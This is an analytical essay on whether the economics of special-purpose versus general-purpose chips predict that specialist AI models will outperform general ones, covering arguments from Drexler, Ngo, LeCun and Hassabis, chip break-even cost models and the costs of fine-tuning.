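# Where the Chip Analogy Breaks for AI Generalists and Specialists

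## The comparison between chips and AI models

The comparison between chips and AI models is an argument by analogy about what form AI will take. A chip built for one kind of calculation usually does it faster and with less energy than a general-purpose chip. Some writers expect AI to develop the same way, with many specialist models that are each better or cheaper at their own work than one large general model. A stronger version of the argument is that no single AI system could therefore pull far ahead of all the others.

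### Chips, weights and the cost of an answer

A general-purpose chip can run any program. The standard example is the central processing unit (CPU), which runs a laptop's spreadsheet, browser and operating system. It reads each instruction from memory, decodes it and fetches the data before carrying out the operation, and these preliminary steps take up a good part of the chip's area and energy. A special-purpose chip has circuits designed for a narrow class of calculations, so its designers can leave out much of the circuitry for those steps and fill the space with units that add and multiply. An application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC) serves a single application. Many chips fall somewhere in between. Engineers first designed the graphics processing unit (GPU) to draw images, but it suits any job made of many simple operations that can run side by side, such as running a neural network.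 Google's tensor processing unit (TPU) is narrower, with circuits laid out for neural network arithmetic.

A neural network's weights, a very large set of adjustable numbers, determine what it does. During training, a computer repeatedly feeds the network examples, measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. During inference, the finished network turns inputs into answers while its weights stay fixed. A language model that uses every weight at every step needs roughly two arithmetic operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition, to produce each word fragment. A model with 7 billion weights therefore needs about 14 billion operations per fragment, and one with 70 billion needs ten times as many.

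A general model, or generalist, is one network trained on broad data and used for many kinds of task, while a specialist model is meant for one task or field. Luis Ceze, chief executive of OctoML, compared generalists to CPUs and specialists to accelerators such as GPUs and TPUs in a guest article for VentureBeat, written when GPT-4 was the usual example of a large general model. A CPU must handle many patterns of memory access and many kinds of operation, and Ceze argues that this versatility takes extra silicon, energy and time. Accelerators do fewer things and use more of their transistors for the task at hand. Because each unit is simpler, a system can also hold more of them. In a model like GPT-4, the same versatility requires more parameters (for practical purposes, weights), rumoured to number in the trillions, plus the computation and memory traffic needed to use them for every answer.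 Ceze would therefore send most work to smaller models, such as CodeLlama for programming or Llama-2-7B for picking names and other items out of a text, and keep the large models for tasks that really need them.

This is mostly a claim about cost. Ceze says CodeLlama has good accuracy, "potentially even better" than a general model's, but he is firm only about the lower price, and the article gives no measurements of either. Ceze also had a commercial interest, since OctoML sold tools for deploying AI models, and companies running many small models of their own were natural customers. None of this makes the argument wrong, but its appeal to physics is weak. Fewer operations do use less energy, but physics does not determine how many weights a task needs, and the analogy depends on that number being small.

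### From better specialists to no dominant system

Written out in steps, the full argument runs:

1. A special-purpose chip beats a general-purpose chip at the task it was designed for.
2. AI models face the same trade-off between breadth and performance.
3. Specialist models will therefore outperform general models, each at its own task.
4. No single general system will therefore gain an overwhelming advantage over all others.

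Even the opening premise holds only if a special-purpose chip repays its design cost before a newer general-purpose chip catches up with it. Ceze argues for the next two steps only as claims about what is cheaper for most work, and does not discuss dominance.

Other people accept the last step, or something close to it, for reasons unrelated to chips. In *Orthogonality is expensive*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that full generality takes a great deal of resources. He leaves open whether the future holds one fully general system, several general systems or many specialists, which depends on how steeply the resources needed rise with generality.

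Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for work on nanotechnology, holds the most developed position close to the last step. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes advanced AI as "comprehensive AI services", a growing collection of systems that each perform bounded tasks, including developing new services. Drexler distinguishes the ability to learn from competence. A fully general learning algorithm could in principle acquire any skill, but limits of time, information and resources rule out a system that has acquired all of them. A system that translates languages or designs aircraft would also gain little from including the machinery for AI development.

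Drexler disputes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of cognitive "superpowers". By Bostrom's definition, an agent has a superpower only if its abilities in some strategic area, such as hacking or economic production, substantially exceed those of the rest of civilisation combined, so at most one agent can hold a given superpower at a time. Drexler replies that superintelligence would bring enormous abilities, which he calls "supercapabilities", but probably not superpowers, because others would probably have comparable abilities. An AI architecture is software, which people can train and run any number of times on different data for different purposes, so the world's total AI capacity should greatly exceed that of any one system.

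That argument does not depend on specialists outperforming generalists, and it would hold equally well if every one of those systems were a generalist, provided different actors controlled them. Even if specialists won every contest, one actor could still dominate by owning the best of them, or by having a general system that could commission and direct them. The step from better specialists to no dominant system is therefore the weakest in the chain of reasoning. Drexler concedes part of this, acknowledging that AI applied to AI research could open a wide gap between the leader and the runner-up, and that such a lead in strategically critical tasks could be decisive.

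Translation, Drexler's favourite example of a bounded service, also fits the analogy poorly. The task is narrow, since the system only takes in text and produces text, yet deeper knowledge of psychology, history, chemistry and engineering could make the system better at it. The designer of a chip for one calculation can remove the circuits that calculation never uses, but the maker of a translation model would find it much harder to tell what could safely be removed.

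Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who discussed the report with Drexler, raised a related objection in *Comments on CAIS*. Ngo finds it plausible that AI services will replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before any one system can do nearly everything, but argues that many complex tasks do not split into separable parts. Ngo's example is writing those comments, which meant keeping an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, revising it along the way and drawing on a wide background. It is hard to see how separate services would divide that work. People also reuse most of the same mental faculties from one task to the next. If AI services need similar faculties, unifying them in one system would be more efficient, especially if that system could pick up new tasks without retraining. Ngo accepts that such a system might contain modules, but objects to modules whose roles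 and connections people have to specify, since learned structure already tended to beat hand-designed structure on the simpler tasks of the time.

Ngo expects unified agents to overtake collections of services eventually, because of their more efficient internal structure and stronger push towards self-improvement. Much of the support for this forecast comes from the example of humans. The point about shared faculties is a stronger objection to the chip analogy, because it challenges the premise that models face the same trade-off as chips. Most of what makes a CPU versatile is overhead during a matrix multiplication. But skill at following an argument is useful in both law and programming, and a model that learns it for one need not learn it again for the other.

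### Finite resources and the no free lunch theorem

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including Turing Award winner Yann LeCun, make a more abstract case for specialists in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026). They argue that a system with finite energy will perform better if it directs that energy at a finite set of tasks than if it spreads it over infinitely many, because each task's share approaches zero as the number of tasks grows. They find the same pattern in ecology, where a generalist organism has traits suited to several environments but the ideal combination for none, and in markets, where competition removes whatever falls below the standard of its niche.

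The argument about finite breadth is the one that matters, because nobody proposes to build a system for infinitely many tasks. For this argument, Goldfeder and colleagues point to "negative transfer". When one network trains on several tasks, the tasks may compete for its capacity or push the same weights in opposite directions, and performance on each can suffer. They grant that training on several tasks can also help if the tasks share structure. Their main example of a specialist is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the three-dimensional shape of a protein, which made large gains with an architecture and training designed for that problem. They doubt that an AI that had to both predict protein shapes and fold laundry would match a specialist at proteins.

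Goldfeder and colleagues make an exception for broad systems that recover specialisation internally. Some large networks already do this by routing each input through only some of their weights. Goldfeder and colleagues take this as an admission that uniform generality fails. Perhaps it is, but such a network is still one product, trained on broad data and used for many tasks, which makes it a general model in the ordinary sense. Once internal specialisation is allowed, little remains of the claim that a general model must lose. Routing also undermines the simple arithmetic behind Ceze's version, since the computation needed for an answer depends on the weights in use, and a very large model may use only a small share of them at each step.

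Goldfeder and colleagues base their mathematical argument on the "no free lunch" theorems, a family of results from the 1990s. David Wolpert's version for learning from labelled examples concerns problems with two possible labels. A learner is any procedure that takes in labelled examples and returns a rule for labelling the rest. Every learner labels exactly 50% of unseen examples correctly when averaged over all possible problems, with every labelling counted equally.

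A small example shows why. Three objects, each labelled 0 or 1, have eight possible labellings. If the learner sees that the first object is 0 and the second is 1, two labellings still fit, one with the third object at 0 and one with it at 1. Any guess about the third object is right in one and wrong in the other. With more objects, the labellings that fit still divide evenly between 0 and 1 for each unseen object, so the labels the learner has seen give it no information about the rest. In a textbook variant that doesn't use averaging, for every learner there is some task on which it very probably does badly while another learner does perfectly.

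Some people have concluded from theorems like these that fully general intelligence is impossible and that worries about it are overblown. AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles on AI risk, rejects this inference because the result holds only over the entire set of theoretically possible sequences. Across all possible problems, a specialized protein model also scores 50%, the same as a general model or a coin. Under the theorem, success on some problems must be offset by failure on others, but a general model can be good at both proteins and laundry by failing on problems that are pure noise, which nobody wants solved.

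Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues make this reply precise in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023). The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data is the length of the shortest program that outputs it, so patterned data have low complexity and random data have high complexity. Nearly all possible data are close to random. If someone picks a string of n bits uniformly at random, the chance that any program at least k bits shorter than the string can output it is at most 2^(1−k). For k = 21, this is about one in a million. Weighting all problems equally therefore gives almost all the weight to problems whose data are close to random noise.

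Labels in real data look different from random ones, and the paper tests this by compression. A classifier that assigns a probability to each possible label can compress a dataset's labels, because likely labels get short codes. Goldblum and colleagues trained networks on several tables of data and two standard image datasets, then added up the sizes of the coded labels, the compressed network and the decompression program. In most cases the total was far smaller than a plain list of the labels, which would be extremely unlikely if the labels had been drawn at random.

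The researchers also looked for a matching preference for simplicity in neural networks. They took tables on subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays, rearranged each row into a small picture and gave it to a network designed for photographs. Although the tables have no spatial structure for such a network to exploit, it learned them well enough for the researchers to prove limits on its error with new data, and those limits accounted for most of the performance they observed. Separately, GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, strongly favoured number sequences that short formulas can generate, and larger versions favoured them more. Untrained language models with random weights also favoured these sequences.

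This means the theorem doesn't prove that generalists must lose, but it doesn't show that they win either. The photograph network did respectably on airline delays, but the experiment didn't compare it with the best method for that task. The theorem and the reply are also about learning algorithms rather than models. A network trained only on airline delays is a specialist, however general the algorithm that trained it, and one good algorithm could produce a thousand specialists or a single generalist. A theorem about all possible problems can't settle which would do better, because that depends on how much the tasks have in common and what it costs to serve them together.

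### General and universal intelligence

LeCun had already argued for specialisation more bluntly on a podcast, calling the generality of human intelligence "simply an illusion", as The Decoder reported in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He said people are bad at chess, for example, because they lack the memory and speed to search through the possible moves. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X in December 2025 that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence.

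Hassabis conceded that, because of the no free lunch theorem, any practical, finite system has to specialise to some degree around the problems it is learning. But he argued that the architecture is general, because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. This is generality in the sense of a Turing machine, the mathematical model of a computer that can run any program, and he regards both brains and today's large AI models as approximate Turing machines. He finds it remarkable that brains evolved for hunting and gathering invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747.

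LeCun's considered answer is in the 2026 paper by Goldfeder and colleagues. They define universal intelligence as the ability to act intelligently in every computable environment, and say that general intelligence, as Hassabis uses the term, seems to mean the ability to adapt to any computable task given time and resources. They think humans have neither. They argue that people have finite memory, time and attention, and so can handle only a small fraction of possible problems, even if the brain is roughly a Turing machine, which the paper does not assume. In their view, people feel general because they cannot perceive their blind spots.

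Hassabis and LeCun both accept that a finite system must favour some range of problems, but they have not settled how wide that range can be before performance on each problem starts to drop. A CPU is general in Hassabis's sense, since it can run any program given enough time and memory, yet a special-purpose chip still beats it on speed. In the same way, a faster specialist can still beat a system that can learn everything. But the sliver of all possible problems that LeCun describes may still contain every problem that people will pay to have solved, and a system that covered it would be general enough for any practical purpose.

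Goldfeder and colleagues would replace the goal of general intelligence with "superhuman adaptable intelligence," which narrows the gap further. They define it as the ability to adapt to outperform humans at any task humans can do, and at useful tasks beyond those, and they would measure it by how fast a system learns. They doubt that one model or architecture could do this alone. Still, a system that can quickly specialize in almost anything has much of a generalist's breadth, so it seems to be weak evidence for specialists over generalists.

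### Two kinds of specialist

The word "specialist" covers AI models made in two very different ways. A developer can train a specialist from scratch, starting with random weights and using only data for the task, often with an architecture designed for it. AlphaFold is an example. A developer can also take a general model's trained weights and train them further on a narrower set of data. Meta made CodeLlama this way, by continuing to train Llama 2, a general language model, largely on program code.

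Ceze's other examples fit the chip analogy no better. Zephyr is a further-trained version of Mistral's 7-billion-weight model, tuned for general conversation. Llama-2-7B and the Mistral model are small general models, not specialists. Ceze's article conflates "smaller" with "more specialized", which is natural with chips, where removing functions frees up space. In neural networks, size and breadth can vary separately, so a small model may be broad, and a developer can narrow a large one without removing any weights.

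A special-purpose chip resembles a specialist model trained from scratch. Its designers may reuse blocks from earlier designs, but the circuit has to be laid out and manufactured for its own purpose, and nobody can turn a finished CPU into a TPU by running it on different data. Similarly, a team that trains a network from scratch for one task has to do all the training itself, and gains nothing automatically when somebody else's general model improves. CodeLlama, by contrast, started from Llama 2, which could already read English and write some code, and its makers could repeat the process when a better general model appeared. If CodeLlama beats Llama 2 at programming, that supports narrowing, but a good part of its performance came from the broad training both models share.

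## What decides between a general and a special-purpose chip

In 1969 the Japanese company Busicom asked Intel, then a new chip maker, for a special-purpose chip to run one of its calculators. Intel instead built a general-purpose processor and programmed it to work as a calculator. The Intel 4004, released in 1971, was the first commercial chip to hold a general-purpose processor, and other companies could adapt it to other products by changing only the software.

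Home electric motors developed in the opposite direction. In 1917, a sewing machine with a built-in motor cost $35, or 28% of an average household's monthly income. For $11.50, the Hamilton-Beach Company sold a single "home motor" that attached to various hand-powered appliances. A century later, appliances have their own motors, which range from 4 watts in a hand-held fan to 1,400 watts in a blender.

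Thompson and Spanuth (2018), in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, attribute the difference between motors and chips to how fast each improved for its price. Powerful motors stayed expensive, so manufacturers matched each motor to its appliance. General-purpose chips improved so quickly that a newer one could overtake a special-purpose chip before the latter had repaid its cost. *Communications of the ACM* published a shorter version of the paper in 2021.

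### Fixed cost and volume

A chip designer has to spend a large sum before the first chip exists, and the sum is the same whether a thousand chips follow or a million. This is the fixed cost, which engineers also call non-recurring engineering cost. *Mozart* (2025), a paper on custom chips assembled from smaller ones, includes in it the photomasks, design software, licences for other companies' circuits, test equipment and the work of adapting software to the new chip. The marginal cost is the cost of making one more chip. If the designer makes V chips in all, each one costs on average:

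unit cost = marginal cost + fixed cost / V

Photomasks are patterned plates that manufacturers use to print a circuit onto silicon with light. Each layer of the chip needs its own plate, an advanced processor can need dozens, and changing the circuit requires new ones. The price of a full set has risen with each generation of manufacturing process. Generations are labelled in nanometres (nm), with smaller numbers for newer ones. According to SemiAnalysis' *the dark side of the semiconductor*, a set costs hundreds of thousands of dollars at 90nm to 45nm, more than $1 million at 28nm and more than $10 million at 7nm, and approaches $40 million at 3nm. *A single stack of glass plates for one advanced chip design* (Rojas, 2026) gives a current figure of up to $30 million.

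Engineers' time and software cost far more than the masks. Thompson and Spanuth estimated the total fixed cost at about $80 million on the newest process of 2018, or $30 million on an older one. In April 2026, industry sources put the cost of designing an advanced AI chip at roughly half a billion dollars, according to a Reuters report in The Star, *Exclusive-Anthropic weighs building it own AI chips, sources say* (2026).

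The consultancy International Business Strategies gives an even higher estimate of $725 million for a fairly large 2nm chip. That includes about $314 million for software and $154 million for verification (checking that the design works), according to Tom's Hardware's *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design*. The estimate is probably too high for a typical chip because it is for a company with no earlier designs to reuse (TechSpot's *A 2nm-capable wafer fab will come with a $28 billion tag*) and probably covers a whole family of chips (Tom's Hardware's *TSMC could charge up to $45,000 for 1.6nm wafers*).

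The more chips a company makes, the less these sums add to the cost of each one. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (2025), a proposal for a chip with a language model built into its circuits, puts the masks at $2–3 million on the old 28nm process. That adds about $250 per chip for a run of 10,000, but only $2.50 for a run of a million. Harry Levinson, a specialist in chip printing, gives a more extreme example in Semiconductor Engineering's *Mask Economics Shape High-NA EUV Adoption*. Only 19 B-2 bombers exist, so a new chip for the fleet would sell 19 copies plus replacements. Even a $1 million mask set would cost about $50,000 per aircraft.

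### One fast chip or a series of improving ones

Thompson and Spanuth's model compares two ways of spending the same money. A user can buy one special-purpose chip, which is faster at first but doesn't improve, or a series of general-purpose chips, each better than the last. The special-purpose chip is the better choice if it does more total computing over the period.

Ps is the special-purpose chip's performance, and Pu is the general-purpose chip's performance at the start. The rate of general improvement, λ, is how much more performance the same money buys each year, so λ = 0.48 means 48% a year. The equivalent continuous growth rate is r = ln(1 + λ), so general-purpose performance after t years is Pu × e^(rt). T is the number of years a series of general-purpose chips lasts if the whole series costs as much as the one special-purpose chip.

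Over T years the special-purpose chip delivers Ps × T. The general-purpose chips deliver the area under a rising curve, which is Pu × (e^(rT) − 1)/r. Setting the two equal and dividing by Pu × T gives the speed advantage at which the user breaks even:

Ps/Pu = (e^(rT) − 1)/(rT)

The right-hand side is the average performance of the general-purpose chips over the period, as a multiple of their performance at the start.

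T depends on the two prices. If a special-purpose chip costs three times as much as a general-purpose one, the same money buys three general-purpose chips in succession. If each of them lasts m years, T is 3m. To work out the price ratio, Thompson and Spanuth assume that both kinds of chip have the same marginal cost, κ, and the same percentage markup. Intel's fixed and variable costs were roughly equal, so they add a second κ for each general-purpose chip's share of fixed cost, making 2κ in all. A special-purpose chip costs κ plus its share of the total fixed cost, TFC, divided among the N chips made. Therefore:

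T = m × (κ + TFC/N)/(2κ) = (m/2)(1 + TFC/(κN))

The calculation uses $30 million for TFC, the cost on an older process. It uses $50 per processor for κ, because Intel sold about 400 million processors in 2015 and spent about $20 billion making them. For m, it uses 4 years, the usual time between PC purchases.

Suppose a company makes 167,000 special-purpose chips while general-purpose chips improve by 48% a year. Each special-purpose chip costs $230, including $180 of fixed cost, and a general-purpose chip costs $100, so T is 2.3 × 4, or about 9.2 years. With r = 0.392, rT is 3.60 and e^(rT) is about 36.6. The required speed advantage is (36.6 − 1)/3.60, or about 10. The general-purpose chip overtakes the special-purpose chip after almost six years and is more than three times as fast by the end, but the special-purpose chip's early lead exactly offsets this.

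Repeating the calculation for other cases gives the break-even volume, the number of chips above which the special-purpose design repays its fixed cost:

| Speed advantage | General chips improve 48% a year | General chips improve 8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100-fold | 83,000 chips | 15,000 chips |
| 10-fold | 167,000 chips | 27,000 chips |
| 2-fold | 1,000,000 chips | 81,000 chips |

The two rates come from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which estimated that processors' performance per dollar rose by 48% a year in 2000–2004, 29% in 2004–2008 and 8% in 2008–2013. Over a decade, performance per dollar grows about 50-fold at 48% a year but only doubles at 8%. Growth in performance regardless of price also slowed, from 52% a year in 1994–2003 to 4% in 2015–2018, according to conference slides by Thompson (2020).

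Thompson and Spanuth consider a tenfold speed advantage realistic because a range of applications gained about that much from Google's TPU. The advantage varies widely with the calculation and is largest when the work splits into many parts that can run at once, arrives in a predictable pattern, needs few memory accesses and tolerates imprecise arithmetic. Nvidia, the leading GPU maker, compiled GPU speed-ups over CPUs ranging from 5-fold for a plasma physics program to more than 35-fold for an image-recognition network. Intel researchers objected that such comparisons often use poorly tuned CPU software, and measured a 2.5-fold advantage after tuning it.

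Databases gain very little from special-purpose chips, although they have more than enough users to pay for one. Customers' transactions arrive unpredictably, and handling them in parallel is dangerous. If two people each withdraw $100 from an account that holds $125, a chip that processed both requests at once could approve both.

### How long chips stay in use

The model's main weakness is that its formula sets no upper limit on T. At 8% improvement, T is 82 years for 15,000 chips, about 46 for 27,000, and nearly 17 for 81,000. No company keeps a processor in service for 46 years. Thompson and Spanuth quote Intel's chief executive, who said in 2016 that the time between PC purchases had risen from four years to five or six.

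If a company makes only 27,000 special-purpose chips, each one costs about $1,160, while a general-purpose chip costs $100. A user whose work splits across several processors could buy eleven general-purpose chips for less than the price of one special-purpose chip. Even if the special-purpose chip were ten times as powerful as a general-purpose one, the eleven chips together would provide more computing power on the first day.

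A simple repair is to retire every chip after m years and compare how much computing each dollar buys in that time. The price of one special-purpose chip buys T/m general-purpose chips, which the user now runs side by side, so the break-even condition becomes:

Ps/Pu = (T/m) × (e^(rm) − 1)/(rm)

With m = 4, the second factor is 2.42 when general-purpose chips improve by 48% a year and 1.17 when they improve by 8%. Keeping all the other inputs, the break-even volumes become:

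| Speed advantage | 48% a year, four-year life | 8% a year, four-year life |
|---|---|---|
| 100-fold | 7,400 chips | 3,500 chips |
| 10-fold | 83,000 chips | 37,000 chips |
| 2-fold | 920,000 chips | 250,000 chips |

With a four-year chip life, slower improvement still lowers the break-even volume in every row, but by a factor of two to four rather than the original five to twelve. In Thompson and Spanuth's most striking comparison, an application with a market of 83,000 chips needs a 100-fold speed advantage at the fast rate of improvement and only a twofold one at the slow rate. With a four-year life, it needs about a tenfold advantage at the fast rate and about a fivefold one at the slow rate. The break-even volumes at the fast rate also drop, because the user no longer has to keep an obsolete chip for nine or sixteen years.

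The exact figures in the original table therefore deserve little weight, especially those for 8%. The finding that slower improvement in general-purpose chips favors special-purpose ones is much more reliable, because it does not depend on how long chips last. Over any fixed period, slower improvement lowers the average performance of general-purpose chips, so a special-purpose chip needs a smaller advantage to be the better choice.

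Some of the other assumptions favour general-purpose chips. In the model, users of these chips benefit from every improvement as it arrives, although they buy new ones only every four years. Thompson and Spanuth argue that organisations constantly replace some of their computers, which smooths out the jumps in performance. But in an organisation that replaces a quarter of its machines each year, the average machine is still about two years old. Thompson and Spanuth also acknowledge a debate over how to measure the price trend behind the 8% figure. If the true rate was higher, the fall in break-even volume was smaller.

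Buyers may not have to choose, because manufacturers could put general and specialised circuits on the same chip, as the computing news site The Next Platform suggested in its summary of the working paper. Nvidia had already added circuits for neural networks to its GPUs, and Thompson and Spanuth report that general-purpose processors occupy less than 20% of an iPhone chip. A phone maker can spread the cost of such a chip over every phone it sells, even if few customers use any one circuit heavily.

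### The cost of rewriting software

The volumes so far don't account for the cost of rewriting software. Most existing programs will not run on a special-purpose chip until programmers rewrite them. Thompson and Spanuth estimate that this costs $11 per line, assuming a programmer earns an average salary and writes five lines an hour. At that rate, rewriting a program of 100,000 lines would cost about $1 million, and rewriting Microsoft Office, which has about 45 million lines, would cost about $500 million.

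In both versions of the model, break-even volume rises in proportion to total fixed cost. The smaller program adds only 3 or 4% to the number of chips needed to break even. Rewriting Office would raise total fixed cost from $30 million to $530 million, which would raise the break-even volume almost 18-fold.

The same proportion applies to the 2026 design costs, but marginal cost has risen too. A 2nm wafer, the disc of silicon from which manufacturers cut chips, reportedly costs $30,000 (TrendForce, *TSMC's 2nm Wafers Rumored to Soar to $30K Per Unit*, 2025). If 115 large chips fit on it, as *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* estimates for its smaller design, the silicon for each costs about $260 before allowing for faulty chips. That is already about five times the $50 that Thompson and Spanuth assumed. The formula uses only the ratio of fixed to marginal cost, so a half-billion-dollar design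 needs more buyers than a $30 million one did, but not seventeen times as many.

Rewriting a program for a special-purpose chip can involve much more than translating it. Dally, Turakhia and Han (2020), in *Domain-Specific Hardware Accelerators*, explain that programmers have usually tuned programs to the balance between a conventional processor and its memory. When a special-purpose chip does the arithmetic in almost no time, the program spends its time waiting for data instead, so the designers have to rework the program and the chip together.

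A chip can be fast enough and still fail because it is hard to program. IBM, Sony and Toshiba developed a specialised processor called Cell, whose first major use was in the PlayStation 3 game console in 2006. They discontinued the line three years later, partly because it was hard to program. Almost every computer already had a GPU for drawing images, but only the most demanding programmers used one for anything else until special programming languages such as Nvidia's CUDA made the work easier.

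The cost of rewriting programs also discourages a return to general-purpose chips. A company that has rewritten its programs for a special-purpose chip would have to pay to rewrite them again, so general-purpose chips would need to improve enough to justify that cost.

### How sales finance improvement

How fast general-purpose chips improve depends partly on how many people buy them. Thompson and Spanuth describe a cycle in which early customers pay for research and better factories, the next chips are faster or cheaper, and more customers buy them. This cycle can last a long time because so many industries can use a general-purpose chip. Intel spent $183 billion on research and factories in the decade to 2017. By one estimate, processors had become about 400,000 times as fast since 1971. The home motor never entered such a cycle because it did not improve enough to displace motors built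 for particular appliances.

Thompson and Spanuth argue that the same links can run in reverse, which they call a "fragmenting cycle". When progress slows, owners keep their computers longer and some users leave for special-purpose chips. That leaves fewer purchases to cover the rising cost of the next generation of general-purpose chips. If they cannot cover it, progress slows further and more users leave. Users with enough demand and calculations that suit a special-purpose chip get much faster chips. Others, such as climate modellers, whose market is too small to justify a chip of their own, stay on general-purpose chips that improve slowly.

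The first stages of the reverse cycle are well documented. Shrinking components no longer brings the gains it once did. *Defying Moore*, another article in *Communications of the ACM*, estimates that moving from a 12nm to a 3nm process speeds up typical neural network work by at most 2.9 times, whereas the industry's traditional trend would suggest eight times. The cost of a leading factory rose 11% a year over 25 years, while chip sales grew only about 5%. A next-generation factory cost about $7 billion in 2017, and TechSpot puts the cost of a 2nm factory at about $28 billion. The number of companies making the most advanced chips fell from 25 in 2002–2003 to four by 2014–2016, and one of those, GlobalFoundries, then dropped out.

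Some users have also moved from general-purpose chips to custom ones. Custom AI chips should account for 27.8% of AI server shipments in 2026, according to a projection in Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026).

The evidence is weaker for the last stage, in which general-purpose chips lose the funding they need as users leave. Thompson and Spanuth calculated that if the trends continued, the market would support only one leading manufacturer by some point between 2026 and 2032. They were arguing that the trends could not continue, rather than predicting this outcome. LaPedus writes in *Foundryecosystem Report* that Intel, Samsung and TSMC are all expanding 2nm production in 2026.

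They also expected special-purpose chips to use older, cheaper processes, so every user who switched would take money away from the newest factories. But AI chips have moved to 3nm, and orders for them help pay for advanced manufacturing that general-purpose chips can also use. A user who switches from CPUs to AI chips may therefore still help pay for the factories that make the next CPUs, though not for the design of those CPUs.

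### Five quantities

Time and the ability to change a chip's function also affect the choice, although neither formula includes them directly. A general-purpose chip can take on a new task with new software, but a special-purpose chip's design can't change after manufacture. If the calculation changes often, each design becomes obsolete before enough buyers have shared its fixed cost. Thompson and Spanuth describe this as a loss of volume over time, since a steady calculation can support orders for years.

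A replacement design takes time as well as money. *Defying Moore* puts a typical design timeline at about 18 months. If general-purpose chips improve by 48% a year, they become 1.8 times as fast for their price during that wait, which removes almost half of the special-purpose chip's advantage before anyone can use it. At 8% a year, they gain only 12%. OpenAI and Broadcom needed nine months for OpenAI's first chip, according to *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor* (Shilov, 2026). *This is how AI should be used* (Roach, 2026) reports that OpenAI used AI to help with the design and that its timeline was half the usual length. Faster design makes a replacement easier, but the manufacturer still needs new masks and has to make new chips.

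When the new chip has finished its wait for the factory, it carries over nothing from the old one except what the designers choose to reuse. Five quantities thus decide between a general-purpose and a special-purpose chip:

1. **Fixed cost:** what the designer must spend on the design, the masks and the software before the first chip is ready.
2. **Volume:** how many chips share that cost, counting all buyers over the years the design stays useful.
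3. **Speed advantage:** how much faster the special-purpose chip does the work at the start. Energy savings can take the place of speed in the same formula.
4. **Rate of general improvement:** how quickly the general-purpose alternative gets better for its price.
5. **Inability to change after fabrication:** how soon a change in the task makes the chip useless and forces the designer to pay the fixed cost again.

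## Making a specialist by retraining instead of fabrication

Adapting a special-purpose chip to a new task requires a revised design, new photomasks and a new production run. Adapting a neural network requires none of these, unless its weights are built into the chip. A developer gathers examples of the new task, trains the network further on existing chips, tests the result and saves the new weights as a file. The machines that ran the old network can load this file, and the developer can go back to the old weights if the new network performs poorly.

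*Glasseek* (2026) turned Qwen3.5-9B, a general language model with 9 billion weights, into an agent that answers questions by searching. Training on worked examples took 16 GPUs about 15 hours. Reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score, then took 32 GPUs about 48 hours, for a total of about 1,776 GPU-hours. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a technical report on a reasoning model, assumes that renting an Nvidia H800 GPU costs $2 an hour. At that price, training the search agent would have cost about $3,550, and it took less than three days. Designing an advanced AI chip costs roughly half a billion dollars and takes at least nine months.

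The comparison is a little unfair because the $3,550 leaves out failed runs, salaries and everything that Alibaba, Qwen's developer, spent on the original model. But Alibaba has already spent that money, and even if the researchers had spent a hundred times as much on their own part, it would have been less than a thousandth of the cost of the chip.

The four main ways to specialise a general model are prompting, full fine-tuning, adapters and distillation. They differ in what they change and in whether they add a one-time cost or a cost for every answer.

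### Prompting

Prompting can specialise a model without changing its weights. The user puts instructions, and often worked examples, into the prompt, the text a model reads before it answers. An accounting firm might paste in its list of account codes and a dozen correctly coded invoices. The specialisation lasts only as long as that text stays in the prompt.

Specializing a model with a prompt has a fixed cost close to zero, but it raises the marginal cost because the model has to process the extra text with each request. For a model with 7 billion weights, a prompt of 2,000 word fragments adds about 28 trillion operations to every answer. The prompt also takes up part of the limited amount of text the model can take in. Providers can avoid much of the repeated work. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the report on two later general models from the same company, describes a system that stores the intermediate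 results for the opening of a prompt on disk and reads them back when a later request begins with the same text.

Fine-tuning takes more computation up front than prompting but adds none to each request. Training takes about six operations per weight for each fragment, and reading takes two, so training on 3 million fragments takes as much computation as reading 9 million, or 4,500 requests with the 2,000-fragment prompt. Above that number, a firm that does not store intermediate results would save computation by training its instructions into the weights, provided the trained model did the job as well. The break-even volume for a chip is calculated the same way, but the threshold for fine-tuning is a few thousand answers instead of tens of thousands of chips.

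### Full fine-tuning and adapters

Full fine-tuning adjusts all of the general model's weights. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) describes what this requires for GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights. Each specialist is a separate 350-gigabyte file, and training one takes 1.2 terabytes of GPU memory because the training procedure keeps extra numbers for every weight it adjusts. But the specialists performed significantly better than GPT-3 did with examples in its prompt. Newer models follow prompts much better than GPT-3, so the difference is probably smaller today.

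An adapter gets similar results from far fewer trained numbers. Each layer of a network multiplies its input x by one or more matrices of weights. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, keeps such a matrix W fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, which training adjusts:

output = Wx + BAx = (W + BA)x

Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns and the developer chooses a rank of 16. A then has 16 rows and 4,096 columns, so it reduces the input to 16 numbers. B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, so it expands those 16 numbers to full length again. The counts are:

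- **W:** 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 fixed weights
- **A and B together:** 2 × 16 × 4,096 = 131,072 trained values

For this matrix, training the adapter adjusts less than 0.8% as many numbers as full fine-tuning would. BA has the same shape as W and can change every entry in it, but its entire contribution to the output is computed from the 16 numbers that A produces. B starts at zero, so the model behaves exactly as before until training changes B.

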